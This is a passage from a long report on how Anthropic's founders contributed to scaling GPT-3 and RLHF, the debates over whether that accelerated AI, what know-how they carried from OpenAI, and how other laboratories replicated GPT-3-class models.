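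In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the top 100 people speeding up AI, but not the top ten. He estimated the effect at a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, or perhaps powerful AI arriving a few days sooner. He called these wild guesses.

His main critic in the comments, whom he calls only Oliver, found this hard to believe. Oliver thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He credited ChatGPT with the equivalent of about $10 billion in extra AI investment, partly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He then raised his estimate of its impact by half after seeing an analyst's estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by January.

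Christiano attributed the success to a free, easy-to-use chat window and to the public not knowing how good the models had already become. OpenAI had two comparable models that offered a partial test, one trained to imitate the answers reviewers rated highest and the other trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI might also have trained the two models on different data, so the difference may not have come from the training method alone.

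Oliver's second test was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft built into its Bing search engine. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. Nobody in the exchange had inside knowledge of the training, so Sydney doesn't settle much.

They disagreed less about the size of the effect. Oliver guessed that the world was investing $200 billion to $500 billion a year in AI, broadly defined. An extra $10 billion is 2 to 5% of that, a figure Christiano accepted. He estimated that ChatGPT's release would speed up by one to four weeks the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks. Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both were guessing, but even the larger estimate is under four months.

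The argument over ChatGPT also has little bearing on GPT-3. Oliver guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than the later step to ChatGPT. Christiano thought the more interesting charge was that safety-minded people had helped train language models at all. His defence of RLHF therefore doesn't cover the work Amodei, Brown, Kaplan and McCandlish did to scale language models. He also wasn't neutral, since he had worked under Amodei and later became a trustee of Anthropic.

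### Building first and releasing later

OpenAI had warned in 2019 that people might misuse GPT-2, and a larger model would be more dangerous. According to Hao, Amodei told colleagues that the danger was no reason to hold back, as long as OpenAI built the model quickly and released it later.

A laboratory with a year's lead can spend six months testing a model and still be ahead, but one that is level with its competitors would fall behind. If someone is going to build such a model anyway, people who care about safety would rather have the lead themselves than leave it to a company that will use it to sell more.

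The plan required that the people who wanted to delay the release also control it, and at OpenAI they didn't. The company began selling access to GPT-3 the month after it introduced the model. Hao reports that several people, including Amodei, complained to board members that Altman had made GPT-3's deployment inevitable while leading those who objected to believe they still had a say. If so, Amodei pushed for the dangerous part of the plan, building the model, but relied on someone else to delay its release.

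A lab's lead also shrinks if competitors can read how it built its models. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic who has supported teams at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, asks of the GPT-3 paper, "why tell them the way?" Altman can't take the blame for publishing the methods, because Amodei and his colleagues put their names to the papers. They had also just seen students rebuild GPT-2 from its paper.

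At Anthropic, the founders could try the plan again, this time with control over the release. In March 2023 the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research rather than deploy it publicly. It began deploying Claude once the gap with publicly available models had narrowed. The delay is good evidence that the founders meant what they said about waiting.

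It's weaker evidence that a company can keep doing it. According to an investor pitch that leaked in April 2023, Anthropic planned to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. Staying near the front is expensive, and investors usually want a product in return.

### Hardware overhang

Another argument for moving early was that waiting would let a stock of unused computing power build up, called a hardware overhang. Suppose chips keep getting cheaper but nobody trains large models. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. The first company to try scaling could then jump from weak models to very strong ones, leaving little time for anyone to study the stages in between. Spending more on large models early uses up the overhang, so later progress has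 to wait for new chips.

In a comment on Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), Christiano called this "another fairly common argument and motivation at OpenAI in the early days." He thought the effect was real, and guessed that it outweighed all the extra work the AI safety community would have done if AI had moved more slowly in the preceding five years.

Ellen quotes this as a good summary of the case, but when another reader asked Christiano to clarify, he said that other downsides of moving faster were even larger, including that the safety community had less time to grow. He was comparing only two effects, so it doesn't follow that OpenAI's early scaling was good on balance. He also attributed the argument to OpenAI in general, so it may not have influenced Amodei or Kaplan much.

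In his 2023 post, he wrote that he would rather live in a world where training a transformative AI system costs $10 billion than one where it costs $1 billion, because a developer who is already spending heavily has less room for a sudden jump. He also expected most of the useful safety work to come from people studying systems similar to the dangerous ones.

*Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal*, a LessWrong post, takes this last idea further. It argues that safety researchers a decade earlier hadn't expected powerful AI to take the form of language models, so much of their work may have been wasted. If only the last few years of research before AGI count, it matters little whether AGI arrives in five years or fifteen, and much more that a large overhang doesn't compress those last few years.

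Altman made a version of the argument in a February 2023 essay, quoted in Lovely's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. He wrote that building AGI sooner was likely to mean a slower final stage "due to less of a compute overhang". Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, was one of the people who reviewed a draft, but that doesn't mean he agreed with it.

The main objection is that demand for chips also speeds up their production. Ellen points out that Microsoft built more data centres for OpenAI and that Nvidia expanded its output. Altman later sought huge investments in chip manufacturing, which would add to the stock he had said he wanted to use up. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says this showed that Altman's argument was "hollow".

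One LessWrong commenter argues that early scaling removed useful barriers to building large models. Before people could use so much computing power, they needed not only chips but also designs that scale, training settings, fast software for the chips, and ways of connecting data centres. Once they had worked these out, chipmakers began designing hardware specifically for large models.

In the discussion of Ellen's post, a defender of the founders accepted that the boom had advanced AI chips but thought the argument still held. He believed that developing language models earlier would bring AGI sooner but make the last stage slower, and he cared more about that stage. Neither of them could say how large the effects were, and Ellen admitted that he didn't know how to model the chip market soundly.

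Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument at a more basic level. They believe nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI system that reliably cares about what its designers want, and that growing AI systems sooner does nothing to solve this. They also think each step in safety research has to wait for the one before. If they're right, working faster later can't make up for lost years.

GPT-3 is a poor example of using up idle hardware, because Microsoft supplied the cluster used to train it as part of a deal with OpenAI. The chips were not already sitting unused. The overhang argument is stronger when people buy most chips for purposes other than AI, so each large order from an AI company weakens it.

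### Leo Szilard and the bomb

In a 2026 interview with CBS News, Kevin Roose traced Amodei's attitude to the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist behind the nuclear chain reaction, whom he called Amodei's scientific hero. By Roose's account, Szilard first tried frantically to keep the discovery secret. When that failed, he joined the Manhattan Project and urged the US government to build an atomic bomb before the Nazis did.

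Roose said Amodei sees AI in the same way, as a technology with such enormous potential and risk that the "good guys" must build it first. This explains how someone can fear a technology and race to build it. Roose was sure the belief was sincere and long-held, not a marketing stunt, but he declined to say whether he agreed with it.

Amodei's group compares less favorably on secrecy with Szilard, who tried to hide his discovery before he helped build the bomb. The group published the scaling laws four months before OpenAI introduced GPT-3. Ellen similarly writes that scaling up nuclear fission was also scientifically interesting, and he thinks people who want time for safety work shouldn't draw their competitors' attention to a faster route.

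The Szilard example also depends on having a rival. Szilard had a specific enemy in mind, while OpenAI in 2019 believed that another company would soon build such models anyway.

### "Moderate accelerationists"

In a 2025 post, Ellen draws on these objections to argue that the founders as a group acted as "moderate accelerationists", repeatedly choosing actions that sped up AI while "offering flawed rationales of improving safety". He says he wrote the post as the case against Anthropic and that it is "not a balanced analysis". He also acknowledges that Sutskever, Radford and others worked on GPT too.

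He criticizes what Anthropic's researchers did more than their motives, and he doesn't deny that they care about safety. He thinks that clever justifications led them to do what a company with no interest in safety would have done, and that RLHF gave them only fairly superficial improvements in return. He argues that customers and governments would have forced any company to make those improvements anyway.

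Some readers objected to the label "accelerationist", which usually refers to people who want faster technological change for its own sake or who hope to hasten the collapse of society. Neither describes Amodei. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 also said that many of Ellen's claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. He cited information he couldn't share and didn't go through the errors one by one, so his reply carries limited weight. But it's a fair warning, because Ellen's post depends heavily on Hao's book.

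Hao believes that Amodei wanted to do right by his principles, and that he also wanted more control over AI so that he could develop it according to his own values. These motives are hard to separate in practice, because anyone who thinks powerful AI is safest with careful developers, and considers himself one, has a principled reason to seek control over it.

The commenter who had argued with Ellen about chips gave the fullest defence. He wrote that if people who fear AI refuse to work on it, the main result is that people who don't fear it build it instead, and any slowdown is small by comparison. He wanted people aware of the risks to work at the leading laboratories, including on making models more capable. But he agreed with Ellen that releasing GPT-3 had clearly sped up AI "with no direct safety benefit".

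## What knowledge did they take to Anthropic?

In 2020 Amodei and his allies gave up on changing OpenAI from the inside and set up their own laboratory. They had to build large models again without OpenAI's code, data or computers. Their speed in doing so gives some idea of how much OpenAI's expertise depended on particular people.

### Leaving "on a clock"

Amodei might have taken his knowledge to an existing rival, DeepMind. According to 龙's summary of Roose's reporting, he considered moving there in 2019, but Kaplan suggested gathering the people at OpenAI who cared about safety and starting a company. In Hao's account, Amodei raised the idea and Kaplan was the first to hear it. In both accounts, the company began with a conversation between Amodei, who led GPT-3, and Kaplan, a physicist who had co-led the work on scaling laws.

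The scaling laws also affected when they left. One person who went with Amodei told Hao, "So if we wanted to leave and do something, we're on a clock." If every new leading model needs much more compute than the last, competing keeps getting more expensive, and a new company that waits too long may never be able to afford it. Had the founders waited, their knowledge would have stayed useful for a while, but they might not have been able to afford the compute to use it.

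The founders were right about how expensive training would become. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. Anthropic's investor pitch, which leaked in April 2023, described a model that would need around 10^25, about thirty times as many, and clusters of tens of thousands of chips. Anyone could have made a similar forecast in 2020, because the formulas were public, but the founders needed some confidence in the formulas to leave their jobs over it.

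### What OpenAI let them take

Before they resigned, the seven used a private Slack channel to discuss which researchers to bring, where to find money and how many graphics chips they would need, according to 量子位's report on Roose's article. Estimating the number of chips took some experience. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives the number of operations, but the number of chips also depends on how much of their rated speed they reach in a real training run, which few people outside OpenAI had measured for a model of GPT-3's size.

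OpenAI couldn't forbid them to compete, because California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that bar employees from joining or founding a competitor. But trade-secret law protects a company's code and documents, so the two sides had something to bargain over. To Vima reports that Daniela Amodei led the talks for the group.

According to two Chinese summaries of Roose's reporting, the group had a few weeks to recruit people from OpenAI and then had to stop for a year. One summary, by 龙, says the group could also take some of OpenAI's internal research documents. The other, by 量子位, mentions the documents only as one of the questions under negotiation and doesn't give the outcome. The group probably did take some documents, but it isn't clear which. Notes on how to run a large training job would have helped a new company far more than a draft of something OpenAI later published.

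The recruiting window also helps explain why counts of the departures vary. Seven people resigned at the staff meeting in December, but To Vima counts the two Amodeis and nearly a dozen others. Anyone who accepted an offer in the following weeks would appear only in the larger figure. The LessWrong thread dated two of the departures to January and February, which fits this explanation.

OpenAI cut off the seven founders' email and locked their laptops before the December meeting ended. When they held their first meeting as a company a few hours later, they had no graphics chips and no data. Apart from any documents OpenAI had agreed to release, they would have to remember what they needed, rebuild it or get it from somebody else.

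### What was public and what wasn't

Much of what the founders needed to know had been published. OpenAI's papers described GPT-3's design and the reasons for making it so large, but left out much of the practical work.

| Area | Public by the end of 2020 | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | The formulas and their constants | Which small experiments to trust |
| Design | Layers, width, batch size and learning rate for eight models | Many of the settings OpenAI tried and dropped |
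| Data | The sources, their shares and the filtering formula | The filtered text |
| Splitting a model across chips | A few sentences | The training software |
| Keeping a run going | Gradual warm-up, growing batches, a limit on gradient size | How to recognise a failing run and rescue it |

OpenAI kept the files containing the filtered text and the training software. The founders could remember the rest of the last column. They could also write the software again, and people usually write a program faster once they have built a working version, because they know which parts caused trouble.

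Knowing how to rescue a failing run is a good example of tacit knowledge. The loss sometimes jumps upwards during training. Engineers regularly save copies of the model, so they can go back to an earlier copy and try again with a lower learning rate or different text. But the loss may come back down by itself, and going back throws away computation done on thousands of chips. An engineer who has watched several large runs has a better idea of when to wait.

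Choosing experiments takes similar judgement, because a team has to divide its computing power between small tests and the next big model. If it runs only small tests, it may not discover until it trains a large model that some of the changes it adopted help only small ones. In 2020 very few people had learned this from a model of GPT-3's size, because nobody had trained one that large before.

Most of the people who had designed and run the GPT-3 experiment left together, so the group knew how a large training run should work. But the colleagues who were best at using the hardware efficiently stayed at OpenAI.

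Brown may also have brought some supplier contacts. Ellen, the critic who called the founders "moderate accelerationists", writes that just before Brown left, he was in late-stage talks with the company Fathom Radiant for cheap access to a supercomputer connected by optical fibre.

### Anthropic's first models

The founders at first planned a company of about 50 people. According to Znews's summary of Roose's book, they meant it to be a safety research laboratory rather than a product business. They guessed that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, so even a small laboratory would need a lot of money.

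In December 2021 Anthropic described its first models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. There were seven, each trained on 400 billion tokens. The paper gives the width of every model as 128 times its number of layers. With that ratio and the formula N ≈ 12 × layers × width², a reader can work out each model's layers and width from its parameter count, N. The training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens.

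| Parameters | Layers | Width | Compute in petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 4 | 512 | 0.4 |
| 42 million | 6 | 768 | 1.2 |
| 197 million | 10 | 1,280 | 5.5 |
| 810 million | 16 | 2,048 | 23 |
| 2.7 billion | 24 | 3,072 | 75 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 5,120 | 360 |
| 52 billion | 64 | 8,192 | 1,440 |

GPT-3's largest model also had a ratio of 128. The largest version of GPT-2 had a ratio of 33, so 128 wasn't an obvious choice. Anthropic seems to have applied GPT-3's proportions to models of every size. It could have copied them from the GPT-3 paper, so this part of the design didn't require secret knowledge.

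Anthropic's researchers did make some changes. Their models could process 8,192 tokens at once, four times as many as GPT-3. About 10% of the training text was Python code. Most of the rest was filtered Common Crawl pages and books from the internet. There were also some smaller collections, for which the paper cites the Pile, a public dataset that volunteers had put together. Anthropic had started without data, but could therefore get some of it free from people who had never worked at OpenAI.

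The team also brought the habit of leaving embeddings out of parameter counts, which had already distorted Kaplan and McCandlish's advice on model size. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* counts parameters this way. Anthropic's vocabulary had 65,536 tokens, so its smallest model had about 34 million embedding parameters on top of the 13 million in the official count. In the largest model, embeddings add only about 1%.

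### How much was the unpublished part worth?

Anthropic's use of compute shows more about the knowledge its founders brought than the shape of its models does. Training the 52-billion-parameter model took about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, or 40% of GPT-3's total. The next table shows three ways to divide that compute between parameters and training text.

| Use of the same compute | Parameters | Training tokens |
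|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2020 formula, at the critical batch size | about 160 billion | about 130 billion |
| Anthropic's largest model | 52 billion | 400 billion |
| 20 tokens per parameter | about 32 billion | about 650 billion |

Anthropic chose a model a third the size its founders' formula recommended and trained it on three times as much text. That ratio was much closer to the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind published the following year. By DeepMind's formula, Anthropic's largest model should have had a loss of about 1.99 nats, compared with 1.98 for GPT-3. The corrected version of the formula gives 2.03 and 2.01. By these estimates, Anthropic roughly matched GPT-3 with less than half the compute. The two companies used different training text, so their actual losses could differ by more.

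This may mean that Kaplan and McCandlish already suspected that their published advice was wrong. If so, it's the clearest sign in Anthropic's early work of valuable knowledge that outsiders couldn't have read. But there are more ordinary explanations. A smaller model takes less compute to run, which matters to researchers who want to do many experiments on it, and Anthropic may have given all seven models 400 billion tokens just to make them easy to compare. OpenAI had also made GPT-3 smaller than the formula advised.

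Anthropic worked fast for a company starting from nothing. The founders had no chips in December 2020, and within a year the company had trained all seven models and written a long study of them. Training the largest would have taken a thousand V100 chips about six or seven weeks at a quarter of their rated speed. That left most of the year for hiring people, collecting text, writing software and testing the results.

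They probably owed some of that speed to experience, but it is hard to say how much. Money could buy chips, and the founders' reputation helped them hire. GPT-3 also helped them hire, by drawing people into AI safety. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Hao's book, describes a rush of people and funding into the field in 2021 and 2022, partly because of the jump in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and says that these newcomers "swelled Anthropic's ranks". Funding for safety research linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by careful calculation, passed $100 million in each of those years, more than double the earlier average.

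In 2021, other companies announced Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG, both more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest model. Those companies hadn't hired any of the founders, so OpenAI's unwritten knowledge was probably not essential for training a large model. More likely, it helped Anthropic avoid some failed runs and saved it some months of work.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, which suggests that the company kept up its early pace. It released Claude later, on the grounds that public models had narrowed the gap. This implies that in 2022 it thought Claude was clearly ahead of anything the public could use. That was Anthropic's own opinion, and the comparison left out whatever OpenAI and Google hadn't released.

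### Did Anthropic keep the knowledge to itself?

In March 2023, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." This policy was a change for a group whose members had published the scaling laws and the design of GPT-3. By then their OpenAI papers were already public, so most of any damage had already been done.

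Anthropic had published mostly safety research by then, but safety research often includes information about how to build models. The 2021 paper gave the sizes and proportions of its models, and the amount and main sources of their training text. In April 2022 Anthropic also described how it had used human feedback to train an assistant to be helpful and harmless, and it released human judgements it had collected for that training. A company that wanted to build a chatbot could use both the description and the judgements.

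Publishing safety work and holding back the rest has a more general problem, which is that safety work can also lead to commercial products. *Gods and Demons* lists scaling laws, code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback among the things that "had begun as AI safety projects" and went on to bring OpenAI commercial success. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* touches on all three. Anthropic's researchers compared results across model sizes, trained some of the models further on Python code, and added a part to some that gives text a numerical score, as a reward model does. They had good safety reasons for each experiment, but people in the same circle had also had good safety reasons at OpenAI, and the company still made products out of the results.

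In Anthropic's favour, little of this was new to its competitors. OpenAI had already published the scaling laws and the basic method for learning from human feedback. Anthropic's early papers made these techniques easier to use but revealed much less than the two OpenAI papers of 2020.

Employees can also take knowledge to other companies. Anthropic's own staff were probably the largest group to learn the founders' methods, and their number grew to about 160 by the summer of 2023 and to several thousand by the end of 2025. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, spent about six months at Anthropic before he left in early 2025 for Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. But he was an expert on reinforcement learning long before he joined Anthropic, so his move is weak evidence of what he learned there.

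By 2026 these moves were so common that it was hard to tell which company any piece of know-how had come from. Renbarger and Weber (2026), in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, report that two co-founders of Thinking Machines were returning to OpenAI, which had lost many researchers to Meta, Anthropic and others over the previous year. They also describe the legal trouble that can come from "intellectual property that lives mainly in the minds of top researchers." People also kept following the founders from OpenAI to Anthropic. In Mint's *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race*, Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research at OpenAI, says he moved to Anthropic because many of the people he most trusted had gone there over the last couple of years.

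Once the one-year limit on recruiting had ended, whatever OpenAI learned after 2020 could reach Anthropic too, so it would be a mistake to credit all of Anthropic's later success to what seven people remembered from GPT-3.

### Did the departure slow OpenAI down?

When Amodei announced that the group was leaving, colleagues on the video call wondered who would train GPT-4. Most of the people who had run the GPT-3 experiment were in the group.

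But OpenAI kept much of this knowledge after Anthropic's founders left. Four of the seven people who had built GPT-3's large models didn't go to Anthropic, and neither did the engineers who ran the clusters. Radford and Sutskever, who had the strongest claims to the ideas behind the GPT series, stayed at OpenAI for several more years. OpenAI also still had the training software, the data and Microsoft's computers, all of which Anthropic had to replace.

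OpenAI also hired new people. According to *Gods and Demons*, the growth in the safety movement that helped Anthropic also "restocked OpenAI's Safety clan". This evidence covers safety researchers, who made up much of the group that left, but it doesn't show how easily OpenAI replaced engineers like Brown.

Losing Brown, Kaplan and the others may have slowed OpenAI, but we can't tell from the release dates alone. Fifteen months passed between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and 34 between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which OpenAI introduced in March 2023. The longer gap would fit a delay, but GPT-4 was also a far more expensive model, and OpenAI spent months testing it before release. The company had also built Codex and ChatGPT in the meantime.

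OpenAI could still forecast a large model's loss, although the departures should have hurt it most there, since both of the people credited with its forecasting had gone. When it introduced GPT-4, it reported that it had predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. It used a power law with an added term for irreducible loss, and cited the 2020 paper by Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues as the source of that form. Both lead authors were at Anthropic by then, but OpenAI could use their method because they had written it down before they left.

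## How did other laboratories learn to build models like GPT-3?

Other laboratories could also use what Kaplan, Brown and their colleagues had published. By the summer of 2022, at least seven groups had announced language models of roughly GPT-3's size. The volunteer collective EleutherAI had also set out to copy GPT-3, but had built a smaller model.

| Published | Months after May 2020 | Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Compared with GPT-3 | Weights released? |
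|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 11 | PanGu-α | Huawei and Chinese partners | 207 billion | about 40 billion | Matched only its size | Undecided at publication |
| May 2021 | 12 | HyperCLOVA (largest) | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | – | Unclear | No |
| August 2021 | 15 | Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | 300 billion | Probably similar | No |
| September 2021 | 16 | HyperCLOVA (mid-sized) | Naver | 82 billion | 300 billion | Smaller; tested in Korean | No |
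| October 2021 | 17 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | Probably better | No |
| December 2021 | 19 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | Better | No |
| February 2022 | 21 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | 420–780 billion | Worse | Yes |
| May 2022 | 24 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | – | Close on tests, probably worse in use | To approved researchers |
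| July 2022 | 26 | BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration | 176 billion | – | Probably worse | Yes |

Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model without going through its maker. The token counts for PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B are calculated from estimates of their training compute, using C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The estimates for GPT-NeoX-20B differ by nearly a factor of two.

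DeepMind was faster than its publication dates suggest. It finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, but waited another year to publish *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that described it.

A model's size is also a poor guide to its ability. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *PanGu-α*, presented the first model on the list with more parameters than GPT-3, but its estimated training compute was only about a sixth of GPT-3's, which works out at one token for every five parameters. They tested learning from examples in the prompt only on the versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. They may have run out of time or money, or met a fault they couldn't fix. Within a year, Huawei and its partners could build a network of GPT-3's size and start training it, but they didn't train it for nearly as long.

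### Ben Cottier's study

The fullest account of how GPT-3's methods spread is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He researched it mostly between April and August 2022, during a fellowship at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3, using papers and other public material. He also interviewed or wrote to about 30 people, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models.

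Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it learned by predicting text and had used at least 10^23 operations in training, about a third of GPT-3's total. He found 13 such models, including GPT-3. His definition measures the computation used in training rather than the quality of the model, so it includes Google's LaMDA-PT, which he thought was probably worse than GPT-3. His list also misses models that had received little publicity. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model would have qualified, but it isn't on the list.

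Cottier concluded that the cost of compute held other developers back most, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right engineering experience. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped them up most, followed by outside sponsors who paid for compute, and then free software for training large models. He was 85% confident that nobody had publicly built a GPT-3-like model without a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million.

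His cost estimates compare GPT-3 with OPT-175B, the model Meta built to replicate it. The brackets give his 90% confidence intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5–33 million) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, with experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15–130 million) | $6 million (4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
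| Time from start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from better chips and better use of them. Meta used Nvidia's A100, rated at 312 trillion operations a second, while OpenAI used the older V100, rated at 125 trillion. Cloud companies charged similar prices for both in 2022. OpenAI's chips reportedly ran at 21% of their rated speed and Meta's at 47%, although laboratories may measure this differently. Together, these two differences meant that a dollar bought about 5.6 times as much computation. A team that waited two years therefore paid much less for the same training run, even if it had learned nothing from OpenAI in the meantime.

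The study has large gaps. Many of its estimates span a factor of ten, and they cover one type of model over about two years. Cottier says many of his main conclusions rest on logical argument and intuition, without much hard evidence. The dates and model sizes are the most reliable part of the study, while his ranking of causes is an informed opinion. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, was one of many people who gave him feedback.

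### How much was experience worth?

Cottier also built a simple model of how far money can replace skill, which bears directly on the value of what Anthropic's founders knew. The cost of copying GPT-3 with rented A100 chips is

cost = Q × p × K × D / U

Q is the number of operations the final run needs, 3.14 × 10^23. p is the rental price, about $0.0026 per 10^15 operations if the chips run at full speed. U is the fraction of full speed the team achieves. K is the total compute the team uses, including tests and failures, divided by the compute for the final run. D is the fraction of the list price the team pays.

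A leading laboratory with its own machines might reach half the rated speed (U = 0.5), use as much compute on preparation as on the final run (K = 2) and pay 30% of the list price (D = 0.3), for a bill of about $1 million. A small team with less experience might reach 30% of the rated speed, use five times the final run's compute in total and pay 63% of the list price, for a bill of about $8.6 million.

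Part of the gap comes from cheaper hardware. Differences in skill (U and K) alone make the second team's bill about four times larger. On these figures, the unwritten practical knowledge of people like Brown could save a laboratory about three-quarters of its compute costs. But a company willing to pay the larger bill could do without most of that knowledge. Cottier thought that a developer with around $10 million for compute could manage with about four people who had two years' combined full-time experience of billion-parameter models, while one with $2 million would need talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had.

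The inputs are guesses, and he was only 70% confident that the model was broadly right. It also assumes that the less experienced team ends up with an equally good language model, which Meta's experience calls into doubt.

### Copying the published design

Papers from the other laboratories show how closely those laboratories followed OpenAI's papers. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) lists the dimensions of Naver's HyperCLOVA models. The next table compares them with those of GPT-3 and PanGu-α, giving the number of layers first and the width second.

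| Parameters | GPT-3 | HyperCLOVA | PanGu-α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125–137 million | 12 × 768 | 12 × 768 | – |
| 350 million | 24 × 1,024 | 24 × 1,024 | – |
| 760 million | 24 × 1,536 | 24 × 1,536 | – |
| 1.3 billion | 24 × 2,048 | 24 × 2,048 | – |
| 2.6–2.7 billion | 32 × 2,560 | – | 32 × 2,560 |
| 6.7–6.9 billion | 32 × 4,096 | 32 × 4,096 | – |
| 13 billion | 40 × 5,140 | 40 × 5,120 | 40 × 5,120 |
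| Largest in each paper | 96 × 12,288 | 64 × 10,240 | 64 × 16,384 |

Kim and colleagues say they modelled their design on GPT-3's, and below 13 billion parameters every size matches exactly. The two teams' designs differ at the largest size, but Kaplan and McCandlish's findings on model shape suggested that this would do little harm.

Zeng and colleagues also copied OpenAI's approach to filtering data, using a similar quality classifier and citing the GPT-3 paper's appendix. They started with nearly 80 terabytes of raw text and kept 1.1 terabytes.

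The published settings also saved poorer groups from searching for their own. EleutherAI took its settings from the GPT-3 paper because it couldn't afford to test alternatives on a 20-billion-parameter model. Cottier estimates that this shortened the project by two weeks to a month. He thought that knowing all the settings would save about 8% of the total compute for a full copy of GPT-3, with a range of 1% to 20%. That is useful but much smaller than the saving he attributes to an experienced team.

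By the autumn of 2021, Kim and colleagues at Naver had published results for models with 39 billion and 82 billion parameters. Both sizes fell between GPT-3's two largest, a range OpenAI hadn't covered. Increasing the size from 13 billion to 82 billion parameters raised the share of exactly correct answers on a Korean reading test from 66% to 69%. They also found that the loss kept falling as models grew, as Kaplan's team had reported for English. The only information they used from OpenAI's staff was already published.

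### Free software from chipmakers

The GPT-3 paper had only a few sentences on how to split a model across thousands of chips. Nvidia published much of the missing detail. In September 2019 it had released Megatron-LM, a set of programs for training large Transformers, written for an 8-billion-parameter model based on GPT-2. In April 2021 it published a paper on how to combine several ways of splitting the work so that training could run on thousands of chips.

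Naver, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all built on Nvidia's Megatron-LM code. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, found it frustrating to use and extend but "really fast". Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who had replicated GPT-2, said that with this code and enough money a high-school student could train a model like GPT-2. Nvidia had a commercial reason to share the code, because everyone who trained a large model with it needed Nvidia's chips.

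Kim and colleagues' figures let us estimate how efficiently an outside team could use the software. They trained a model with 82 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens in 13.4 days, using 1,024 A100 chips. Using the approximation C ≈ 6ND, the training took 7.4 × 10^22 operations, or about 62 trillion per second on each chip, which is 20% of the chip's rated speed. OpenAI's reported figure for GPT-3 was 21%. Naver had therefore roughly matched OpenAI's efficiency within 16 months, though on newer chips and with a model half the size.

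Huawei had its own equivalent software, MindSpore, and trained on 2,048 of its own Ascend processors, so by the spring of 2021 neither American chips nor American code was strictly necessary. Zeng and colleagues combined five techniques. They used OpenAI's two methods of splitting a model across chips, ran copies of the model on different pieces of text, spread out the running averages that training requires, and saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. They then released the software for others to use.

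### Knowing that it worked

Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but lacked the conviction that it would be worth the money. They didn't need free software or a recipe. Even Brown had been only 60% confident in the forecast for GPT-3. After the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, other laboratories could see the results before deciding whether to spend the money.

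Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked on language models, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" to build a model like GPT-3 even before OpenAI did, but she was less sure they would have made it a priority. She also thought specialists found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. This suggests that the demonstration mattered more to the people who approved budgets than to researchers.

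The paper alone attracted little attention. OpenAI had written it to avoid hype and published it without the blog post that usually accompanied a big result. For about six weeks afterwards, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2% of their later peak. They rose sharply after 11 July 2020 and peaked in the week of 19 July, when early customers of the API were posting examples on Twitter, many of which showed GPT-3 writing working code. The product therefore did more than the paper to make GPT-3 famous, and the company, rather than the researchers who wrote the paper, decided to sell it.

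OpenAI's caution also gave other groups a motive to build their own models and release the weights. The company kept GPT-3's weights to itself, so others couldn't download the model. Zeng and colleagues give this limited access and the mostly English training text as their reasons for building a Chinese model. Naver had a similar reason, since less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text was Korean. Meta and BigScience complained that researchers couldn't properly study models that only a few companies controlled.

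### Geoffrey Irving's memo

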